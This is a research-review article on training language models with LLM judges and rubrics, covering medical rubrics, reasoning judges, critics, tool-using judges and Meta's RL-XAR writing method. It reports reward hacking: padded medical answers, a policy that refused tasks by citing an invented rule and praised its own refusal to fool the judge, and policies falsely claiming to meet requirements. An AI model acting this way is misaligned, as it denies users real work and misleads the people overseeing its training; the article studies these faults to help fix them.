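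Mahmoud and colleagues tested for omissions in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared answers from the trained policy with answers from the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same models graded both times, so the difference comes from the rubric.

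Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Another 8.6% depended on avoiding a fault, such as a false statement. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers rose the most of any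 category, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

A hypothetical example shows why longer answers can score higher. Suppose a rubric has 100 points, 4 of which depend on making no false statements. An extra paragraph has a one-in-five chance of meeting another criterion, worth 5 points, and a one-in-five chance of introducing a false statement. On average it gains 1 point and loses 0.8, so the policy raises its expected score by adding it. After the first false statement, further ones lose no more points. The rubric also doesn't deduct points for wasting the reader's time.

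The longer answers contained more errors, mainly because they made more claims. When the policy met more of the presence criteria on a question, it tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false stayed about the same. That stable proportion does not help a patient who acts on one of the extra false claims.

There are reasons to treat the 78.4% with caution. The graders had no rubric for the particular question, but they were told to rate conciseness and relevance, to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These standards are sensible, but they count against the kind of answer that training had produced. No people compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, the original model won only about 57% of the comparisons with a clear verdict, and its overall rating was just 0.24 points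 higher. In science with the strong judge, the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons, so the loss was smaller there too. Each setting also had only one training run.

The broader finding is still hard to dismiss, because all three graders agreed on the direction of every major change. It also casts some doubt on the rising HealthBench scores, since 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics rewards the presence of content. Such a test can confirm that a model covers more of what doctors want to see, yet miss most of the padding. The blind comparison by Xie and colleagues is better evidence of a real gain in this respect, because their readers could consider any fault, but that gain started from a much weaker model.

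### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before scoring should make fewer mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this on general requests rather than medical ones. Researchers at Meta and Yale used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the medical experiments, as the standard of quality and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning. Each small judge provided the reward for training a policy, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policy's answers.

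Policies trained against judges that didn't reason all reached nearly the highest possible reward, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

The scores that GPT-OSS-120B gave to policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy earned high scores by refusing the task and then praising the refusal. Asked for 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, it refused and cited an invented rule against writing texts of any length. It then added a marker to suggest that its answer had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 examples that the researchers checked by hand.

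GPT-OSS-120B gave such answers high scores even though its instructions contained safeguards against manipulation. Rewriting the instructions to target this trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Both judges come from OpenAI, so the trick might have worked less well on a judge from another company.

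A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers hardly predicted what would happen in training. In this comparison, 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's final scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | High, through deception |
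| 8B, reasoning first copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | High, through deception |

The third and fourth judges were almost equally accurate but had opposite effects. A likely explanation is that a judge that copies GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also copies its errors, so a trick that wins an undeserved high score from the small judge also wins one from the large judge. The second row matters for rubrics because GPT-OSS-120B wrote criteria for every request. These criteria made the judge more accurate, but the policy still exploited it.

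Xie and colleagues found a milder version of the same mismatch in science. Their 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often than their 1.7-billion-parameter judge, but the policy trained with the larger judge scored 0.506, compared with 0.643 for the policy trained with the smaller one. The larger judge may have given so many answers top marks that GRPO had few differences in score to use.

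This experiment also makes the strong judge's good results in medicine less reassuring. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to the panel there, but training lasted fewer than 500 steps. The two set-ups differ too much to compare step for step, and a refusal would fail most criteria in a medical rubric, but a judge that is reliable in a short run may still become unreliable in a longer one.

### Looking for the likeliest fault

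Rubrics mostly reward an answer for its merits, and one remedy is to train a model to look for its faults. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic against the policy. The critic reads an answer and identifies its most likely error, such as a date in a biography. An outside check then determines whether the error is real. If it is, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the policy 0; if not, the rewards are reversed. Both models keep learning, so the critic can adapt as the policy makes new kinds of mistakes.

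In effect, the policy's reward depends on its worst fault:

$$R(\text{answer}) = \min_{c}\, R(\text{answer}, c)$$

where $c$ ranges over everything that could be checked. With an ordinary rubric of 20 equal criteria, one failure leaves a reward of 0.95. Here a single failure brings the reward down to 0 if the critic finds it, so extra claims are a risk for the policy.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies and checked the facts against Wikipedia. The average number of false facts fell from 12.0 to 3.0, while the number of correct facts rose from 22.5 to 24.3. Checking every fact in every answer gave slightly worse results and took almost six times as many checks. The method also slightly improved programming when it used test cases instead of facts.

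Two variations of the method, tested on a smaller model, show what it depends on. When the outside check returned random verdicts, the policy became a little less accurate than before training. When the critic stopped learning, the share of facts that were correct rose as much as with a learning critic, but this was partly because the policy said less, and its number of correct facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8. Medical rubrics encouraged the opposite fault, but saying too little could be just as harmful in medicine, for instance if an answer about a burn left out when to see a doctor. The method also needs a way to check whether the critic's complaint is right. A date of birth can be checked against Wikipedia, but there is no comparable source for checking whether an explanation is confusing.

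### Giving the judge tools

Other repairs rely less on the judge's reading. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, describe ReVeR, a judge that can write and run short programs. It uses code to count words or search for forbidden terms, and decides by reading only where code can't help. In one example, the answer must contain the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR's program counts 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, so ReVeR chooses the first. Rubric-ARM, a judge that had written the same criterion but could only read, chose the answer with 13 in every trial.

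Training with Rubric-ARM, a judge without tools, raised a policy's score on Arena-Hard from 52.9 to 62.0 but lowered its success at following instructions that a program can check from 72.1% to 63.4%. Of its 541 answers on the second test, 56 explicitly claimed to meet the requirements, compared with one before training. Policies trained with ReVeR, which can count an answer's words instead of relying on its claim about length, made such claims at most twice and followed 76.0% of the prompts correctly.

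ReVeR helped much less with general quality, where final Arena-Hard scores were between 52.5 and 56.0. Criteria such as relevance and sound reasoning still depend on the judge's interpretation. Liu and Wang also found a new problem with rubrics. When they trained the rubric-writing model so that its rubrics picked the preferred answer more often, the rubrics became less like those written by experts. They contained fewer explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and more generic qualities, such as accuracy.

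*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose use of tools addresses two of the judging errors in medicine. In the system, developed at Huawei for questions about images, one model extracts a value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model sees neither the image nor the correct value, so it can't fill in what the answer failed to state or accept a related value as close enough. The system also gives no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion, so a policy can't make up for a serious mistake by adding optional detail.

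This raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training on final answers alone. Most of these benchmarks have definite answers, so they provide little evidence about the criteria that a judge still scores.

A program that counts words or a critic that finds false dates can't catch a fault that nobody has thought to check for. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the absence of faults, writing criteria against particular failures, or updating the rubric during training, but they haven't tested these ideas. In one run, Gunjal and colleagues left out the pitfall criteria, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They think the model-written pitfalls didn't cover the mistakes the policy actually made. The pitfalls may instead have helped in ways that HealthBench barely measures, since it emphasizes the presence of content.

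## Can a judge learn to recognise slop?

In the medical experiments, training against a rubric nearly tripled the length of the answers, and graders who didn't have the rubric mostly preferred the shorter originals. The problem is harder for essays and stories, because they contain few facts that a judge can check. The judge has to notice padding, a flat opening or a misplaced paragraph, and give credit for what a good writer left out.

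### How far readers agree

A judge can learn a standard only if readers share it to some extent. The copy editors in Shaib and colleagues' study hardly agreed on which texts were slop, although they often marked the same passages. Their disagreement is a little less discouraging than it looks, because they gave the overall label before marking passages, so it records a first impression, and because their agreement on it was fair or moderate when only the news articles were counted. Readers may also find it easier to compare two texts than to label one. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research from 1982 in which experts agreed well when ranking stories and poems.

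Fein and colleagues tested AI judges on pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The story with more upvotes counted as the better one. To make the votes more meaningful, they dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so it couldn't have won by having more time to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the longer story had won 65% of the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

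The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story in 73% of pairs. That model dates from early 2025, so current models may well do better. Small open models picked the more popular story in 56% to 60% of pairs, and reward models trained on the Reddit pairs did so in 78%. Writing out reasons before the verdict lowered a trained judge's accuracy to 72%, although it had helped judges of mathematics. The trained judge had copied its style of reasoning from GPT-4.1, so the drop may have come from the explanations it wrote rather than from the practice of explaining.

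Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the votes themselves. Suppose the upvotes identify the better story with probability $q$, the judge does so with probability $a$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then agree in a share of pairs equal to

$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

An agreement of 78% means that the judge is right 90% of the time if $q$ is 0.85, but only 81% of the time if $q$ is 0.95. Nobody knows $q$, and the judge's mistakes are probably related to the voters' mistakes, because a judge trained on a forum's votes also learns the forum's tastes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline.

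The trained reward model did much worse on stories written by models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write stories for 40 prompts, then ranked the stories with the reward model. When 46 crowd-workers compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories for each prompt, they chose the top-ranked one only 56.4% of the time. The stories may not have differed much in quality, but GRPO also relies on the judge to rank groups of similar stories, written by the policy in training.

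### Why ordinary judges pick the model's version

*Aligning Autoresearch* describes a test that compares a model's writing with an expert's. The Meta researchers took a well-written computer-science paper, removed its abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length from the rest of the paper. A judge then read the paper with both versions of the section and chose the one it thought was better. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as writers and as judges, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers report that the judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the combination of writer and judge.

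Rubrics made this worse. GPT-5.6 wrote general instructions for creating a rubric for any missing section, and the model's section scored higher every time on the resulting rubrics.

Much of this failure comes from using the kind of rubric that worked in medicine. Meta's starting instructions ask for criteria that name the concrete claims, methods and results a strong section of the particular paper must convey. The model writing the rubric sees the rest of the paper, so it lists whatever is important anywhere in it. Suppose the paper tests a new translation method on six languages. The rubric for the introduction might give points for naming the languages, the amount of training data and the main score. A model's introduction includes all of these, while the author's explains why translation fails for rare languages and loses points for keeping the details for later. Meta found that such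 rubrics rewarded a "mini-paper" inside each section.

Polish is also easier to score than a writer's judgement. A judge can assess fluency from the text alone, but it has to compare the text with alternatives to assess whether the writer chose the right emphasis. Shaib and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which reward models gave too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

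Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) describe a model that compared a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, with an AI-written version of the same scene. In the AI version, the narrator announces that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred the AI version and praised its emotional depth, but called Ernaux's descriptions literal. This could be a preference for familiar prose or for prose that states its meaning outright. The two are hard to separate because models tend to state meaning outright in their own writing.

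### Rewriting the instructions until the expert wins

Meta's remedy takes for granted that the expert's version is better and treats any other verdict as a fault in the rubric. The researchers call the method Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, or RL-XAR. They don't edit the rubrics directly. They revise the instructions from which a model writes a new rubric for each text:

1. A model reads the paper without the missing section and follows the instructions to write four to six weighted criteria.
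2. A judge scores the expert's section and a model's section from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program works out the weighted average and deducts points if the section is much too long or too short.
3. Another model, the optimiser, receives the average scores and a summary of each case, starting with those in which the expert did worst. The summary includes the judge's one-line reasons. The optimiser then rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour.
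4. The cycle repeats, and the researchers keep the version of the instructions that worked best.

The model that writes the rubric isn't given the expert's section, so developers can use the finished instructions on new tasks that have no expert text.

In the first trial, the optimiser worked with 32 sections from eight papers, and the researchers checked the result on 20 sections from five held-out papers. On the held-out papers, the experts' sections initially scored 4.2 points lower than the model's. They moved ahead in the fourth round of revision and led by 2.76 points in the fifth. Over the trial, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections.

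The revised instructions give the most weight, 35% to 40%, to "scope discipline", which means keeping out material that belongs in another section. Leaving such material out counts as a merit. One minor detail from elsewhere limits the score on this criterion to 5, and a list of results limits it to 2. Suppose the criterion has a weight of 0.4, and two introductions would each deserve 8 on everything. If one of them also lists the paper's results, it scores

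$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 8 = 5.6$$

while the other keeps its 8. Under the original instructions, the list of results would probably have earned it points.

This corrects a real fault, but some of the new rules are cruder than expert practice. For example, the instructions treat any mention of a paper's own method in its related-work section as a critical failure. Many good papers use that section to explain how their method differs from earlier ones, and *Aligning Autoresearch* does this too, naming RL-XAR and describing its advantages. An optimiser that learns from eight papers can easily find a rule that separates them from a model's imitations but isn't a rule of good writing.

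### Training a writer against the new rubrics

Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 2,240 sections from 561 papers. A much larger Qwen model applied the rubrics and supplied the reward for GRPO. After one round of training, the researchers looked for new rubrics that separated the experts' writing from the improved model's, and trained the model again on both sets of rubrics. They made a third set the same way but used it only for testing.

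GPT-5.6, which had taken no part in the training, judged the final tests. The scores are scaled so that the expert's original gets 10, and a score above 10 means that the judge rated a model's section higher than the expert's:

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
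| After two rounds of training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

Meta ranks the writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained model first with 9.60. This is sensible because a model can do well on a rubric by learning only that rubric, as the second row shows. One round of training raised the score on the first rubrics from 8.1 to 11.0, but lowered it on the second from 10.4 to 7.0 and did not improve it on the third. A developer who had looked only at the first rubrics would have concluded that the model now wrote better than the experts.

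The second round repaired the damage and raised the score on the third rubrics from 8.4 to 9.6. That gain is the best evidence in the table, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the optimiser had designed them to expose the model's remaining faults. The model's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is less convincing, because the two tie on the third rubrics and Claude scored lowest on the first, which it had not trained on.

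Under the second rubrics, eight of the ten models tested, including the untrained Qwen model, scored higher than the experts. The optimiser had built these rubrics to catch habits that the Qwen model picked up in its first round of training. Other models don't have those habits, so they can score well without writing at an expert level.

Meta applied the method to two other kinds of writing, with one round of training for each. In the story task, the model continued a novel by a Nobel laureate or an early Pulitzer winner from the middle of a scene. In the other, it wrote a section of a Wikipedia article that the site's editors had rated good or better:

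| Writer | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

The impressive story score may be misleading, because the model had trained on the same kind of rubrics used to score it, and Meta made no second or third set to check the result. In the section-writing experiment, such a score was misleading after only one round.

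Meta blames the small Wikipedia gain partly on the judge used in training. To compare judges, the researchers had each apply the same rubrics to human originals and to sections by Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1. A positive number means that the judge scored the human text higher:

| Judge | Papers | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.65 | +4.52 | +2.64 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +2.76 | +2.77 | +1.07 |
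| The large Qwen model used in training | +1.95 | +2.22 | +1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.15 | −0.80 | −1.16 |

Qwen3.5-27B preferred the machine-written stories and articles even with rubrics designed to expose them, so good instructions don't make up for a weak judge. But the table doesn't fully support Meta's explanation. The judge used in training found about half the gap that GPT-5.6 found in stories, and a little less than half in Wikipedia articles, yet training worked far better for stories. Missing knowledge may better explain the difference. The model writing a Wikipedia section gets little more than a title and a heading, often for an obscure subject, and training against a rubric can't teach a 27-billion-parameter model facts it never learned.

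### What the human readers compared

In two small blind tests, Meta's researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's. They chose it by 16 to 2 for sections written for their own papers and by 19 to 1 for story continuations. Luck is unlikely to explain these results. If the two models were equally good, a result as lopsided as 16 to 2 would come up about once in 760 tries.

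But the readers compared the trained model only with the untrained version, not with the expert originals or the frontier models that it outscored on the rubrics. Including the originals in the section test would have been awkward, because the researchers would have recognised their own prose. They had also developed the method, so they knew what the rubrics rewarded, and the main fault they found in the untrained model's sections was weak focus, which the rubrics penalise most. Their complaint about its stories, that they used stale similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth", was more independent of the rubrics.

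These 38 judgements support the claim that the method makes a mid-sized model write noticeably better, but not Jason Weston's larger claim to have solved the slop problem. According to Novaknown, nobody outside Meta had tested the method as of late September.

### Quality, or the marks of a human author?

RL-XAR resembles a generative adversarial network, an older technique in which one model produces images and a second learns to tell them from photographs. The second model can use any difference it finds. A rubric optimiser could likewise rely on signs of human authorship, such as semicolons or long paragraphs, and the policy would then learn to imitate them.

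As a precaution, Meta's researchers told the optimiser to widen the gap through quality and not "superficial tells". They also gave it only the scores and the judge's brief reasons, not the texts, so it couldn't count surface features such as semicolons. The rules it wrote describe what a section should contain. Readers can agree or disagree with them, which is an advantage over a reward model's unexplained score.

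The researchers also checked whether the gap depends on the quality of the human writing. They used the learned rubrics to compare papers of high, medium and low quality with sections by GPT-5.6. The human originals led by 1.39 points in the high-quality papers, 0.95 in the medium-quality ones and 0.37 in the low-quality ones. If the judge had only detected human authorship, the lead should have been about the same in all three groups. The judge still scored poor human writing slightly above GPT-5.6's, perhaps because even a mediocre author knows not to summarise the whole paper in the introduction, or because some of the score does depend on who wrote the text.

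The check is also partly circular, because an AI model's ratings determined which papers counted as "expert" writing. Meta had Muse Spark 1.1 rate 400 papers for clarity, concision and other qualities, then used the 13 highest-rated papers to develop the rubrics. The novels and Wikipedia articles don't have this problem, since prize juries and Wikipedia's editors endorsed them.

Surface features give a more direct answer. Meta measured 12 of them with a simple program, for the human stories and for the models' continuations. Five are shown here:

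| Feature | Human | Untrained | Trained on rubrics | Trained on rubrics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Average sentence length, in words | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Questions and exclamations per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Overall similarity to the human text | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
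| Score from the rubric judge | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

If the judge had rewarded the surface features of human writing, training should have moved the model closer to the human figures. Instead, the model moved slightly further from them overall, while its rubric score almost tripled. So the judge was responding to something else, which is moderate evidence that it had learned about quality.

The same figures also show that the model's sentences doubled in length, becoming much longer than the novelists', and that it wrote fewer paragraphs. A human editor would probably have noticed, but the judge did not lower its scores for these changes.

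The last column comes from a second reward, which a program calculates. For each feature, the program measures how far the model's text is from the human original of the same passage, in standard deviations of human writing. The feature scores 1 if the distance is at most one standard deviation, and the score falls steadily until the distance reaches four. The final reward is

$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} \times \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12} s_f$$

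where $s_f$ is the score for feature $f$. Because the two parts multiply, the policy can't make up for strange punctuation by scoring higher with the judge without limit, and human-looking punctuation is worth little in a bad story. The addition brought sentence length and semicolons back towards human levels at no cost to the rubric score.

A program that uses little compute can therefore stop the policy from drifting in ways that the judge misses. But this reward explicitly favours resemblance to a human text, which critics suspect the rubrics also do implicitly. A dull story can have the same sentence lengths and number of semicolons as an interesting one. *Antislop*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has the same limit. It finds words and phrases that a model uses far more often than people do, and trains the model to avoid them. That makes the text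 less recognisable as AI writing and less irritating to read, but a policy that avoids every overused phrase can still produce text without substance.

Meta stops the cycle of new rubrics and training when the optimiser can no longer find a gap between the experts' writing and the model's. The model may now write like an expert, or the optimiser may not be good enough to detect the remaining difference. Optimisers do differ in this ability. When the researchers tried three on the same task, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found instructions that favoured the experts, but Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to.

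### Learning from editors' corrections

Chakrabarty and colleagues start from expert edits, which makes it easier to tell good writing from merely human writing. Their training data come from 1,282 model-written paragraphs, each revised by a professional writer. The two versions tell the same story in mostly the same words, and differ where the editor found something to fix, such as a cliché or an unnecessary explanation. Meta's pairs, by contrast, can differ in every sentence. An edited paragraph still contains some human phrasing that a reward model could learn to favour, but much less of it.

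Each paragraph also has quality scores from 1 to 10, one from before editing and one from after. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 of the pairs to pick the better paragraph, predict the scores, or do both. They tested the models on 4,729 comparisons from five collections, mostly labelled by experts. The comparisons include pairs of human texts, pairs of AI texts and mixed pairs.

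The best reward model chose the better text 74% of the time. Language models not trained for this task, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored at most a few points above the 50% expected from guessing, and some scored below it. They did especially badly when comparing human writing with AI writing, because they tended to prefer the AI text. These models are now old, but Meta's results with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 suggest that newer models have the same bias.

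Nine experienced writers then compared new paragraphs that a model had drafted and revised in several ways. They agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point. Both figures are well above the 56.4% in the Reddit study, although the reward model had learned from 1,000 pairs, compared with 43,827 in that study. One test used writers and the other crowd-workers, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that a judge learns more from a few careful corrections than from a great many votes.

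| Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | Reddit votes on human stories | 73% |
| Reward model trained on Reddit votes | Reddit votes on human stories | 78% |
| The same kind of reward model | Crowd-workers, on AI stories | 56.4% |
| Reward model trained on expert edits | Five collections of labelled pairs | 74% |
| Reward model trained on expert edits | Experienced writers, on AI paragraphs | 66% |

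Chakrabarty and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of several revisions and didn't train a policy against it, so they didn't test whether a policy could learn to exploit it.

### Models as reviewers of research

Models do much better at reviewing papers, another task that calls for judgement. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers. The 134 human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well for constructive comments on a draft before its author sends it to a journal. These reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the instructions the experts had received and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

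Most of the judgements in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) came from another AI model, GPT-5.5, which compared the two reviews of each paper and chose the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals also compared 10 of the pairs, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each. They chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements.

Because an AI judge might favour another AI, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage, and they also kept it among reviews of similar length. GPT-5.5 first compared the reviews without seeing the paper, so it could have rewarded confident nonsense. When it also read the paper, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI reviews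 also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

The editors' verdicts are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on an AI judge, but they cover only ten pairs. The study also didn't measure whether following the AI's advice improved authors' papers. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (2026), the sociologist Hendrik Erz calls the study's method flawed but considers its ethics decent.

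Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 articles at the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. The CMU Paper Reviewer project, at Carnegie Mellon University, had scientists assess every comment separately instead of judging each review as a whole. In that project, GPT-5.2, an older model than Claude Opus 4.8, matched or beat the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

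*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a finding that scores from an AI reviewer developed at Stanford agree with a human reviewer's scores about as closely as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other. Human reviewers often disagree, so that standard isn't very demanding.

Models are better suited to reviewing papers than to judging introductions. The rapidPeer instructions ask for comprehensive comments, so broad coverage, which misled Meta's judges, is a merit here. An editor can also often check a reviewer's complaint, for example by comparing a table with the text it supposedly contradicts. The study therefore shows that a model can find many real weaknesses in complex work. It provides much less evidence that a model can tell which of two sound papers matters more, and Turner would leave that decision to an accountable editor.

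In one study, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote reviews that experienced editors preferred to those of paid experts. In the other, it was one of the two judges that usually preferred a model's section to the author's. Meta's judges had already reasoned step by step before deciding, so asking them for longer explanations probably wouldn't have helped. The lack of a good standard for what an introduction should leave out seems to have hurt them more than any inability to read a paper closely. The learned rubrics supply such a standard for one kind of document, but developers would need other expert texts to find one for a legal memo or a business plan.

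## Training writers with the model's own judgement

Many developers lack both the expert texts that Meta's rubrics start from and a judge much stronger than the model they want to train. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge during training with programs that check answers for keywords and stylistic features. These features come from reference answers, so the method still requires good writing to start from. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither reference answers nor a stronger judge. It trains a small model to write short fiction, with a copy of the same model as the only judge. People contribute only 13 general criteria, from following the prompt to originality.

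### Can a model pick its own best story?

The method depends on the generation-verification gap, the advantage of judging over producing, which Motwani and colleagues define in a way that they can measure. Let $Q$ be the quality of a story, from 0 to 1. The model writes $N$ stories for a prompt and picks the one it considers best. The gap is

$$\text{gap}_N = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\text{the model's pick from } N)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\text{a single story})\big]$$

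where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and stories. A model that picks at random has a gap of zero.

To test for a gap, the researchers had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each compare every pair among $N$ of their own stories and pick the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared these picks with unselected stories. The picks won more than half the time even at $N = 2$, and more often as $N$ grew. The larger model gained more than the smaller one at every $N$. So small models can tell their better stories from their worse ones to some extent, if GPT-5.2 is right about which are better. The test would count a flaw as quality if both GPT-5.2 and the Qwen model preferred stories with that flaw.

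When a judge chooses between two stories, the average gap in quality between its pick and a random pick is the difference in quality between the stories multiplied by how much the judge's accuracy exceeds chance. If one story scores 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the judge picks the better one 65% of the time, its pick averages 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a random pick. The gain of 0.03 is the 0.2 difference in quality multiplied by the judge's 0.15 advantage over chance.

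The gap falls to zero if the policy's stories all become equally good or bad, or if the judge can no longer tell better stories from worse ones. It turns negative if the policy starts producing faults that the judge rewards. Motwani and colleagues prove that, as long as the gap is positive, a small enough training step in the direction of the judge's preferences raises average quality. The proof covers one idealised step and doesn't guarantee that quality will keep improving over a long run.

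### Rewarding wins instead of scores

During training, the policy writes eight stories for each prompt. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares all 28 pairs. Each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so a story with five wins gets 5/7.

The average reward in every group is 0.5, however good or bad the stories are. A judge that must pick a winner always gives GRPO some differences in reward to learn from, whereas a judge that gives scores may give nearly everything top marks. *UniCreative* (2026) adds that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without something to compare it with, while a comparison between two answers to the same prompt isn't affected by how hard the prompt is. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same win-rate reward, with a specially trained judge, to train a model to propose research ideas.

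Comparisons don't remove a judge's biases. If the judge is biased toward long stories, the longest of the eight will tend to win. The average reward never changes, so it can't show whether the policy is improving, and developers need a separate test.

### Adding one criterion at a time

The judge compares stories on one criterion at a time. An overall verdict wouldn't show whether a story had won for its plot or its dialogue. Motwani and colleagues calculate that when 13 criteria count equally towards a verdict on two closely matched stories, the verdict carries about 1/169 as much information about any one criterion as a separate comparison would.

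Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally:

| Criteria in use | Weight of the newest | Weight of each older one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 13 | 1/2 | 1/24 |

The first three criteria are following the prompt, a coherent plot and believable characters. Suppose a story beats five of its seven rivals on the first, three on the second and six on the third. Its reward is

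$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac57 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac37 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac67 \approx 0.71$$

The researchers chose to change the target every 100 steps after training models on a single criterion. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

### What the training achieved

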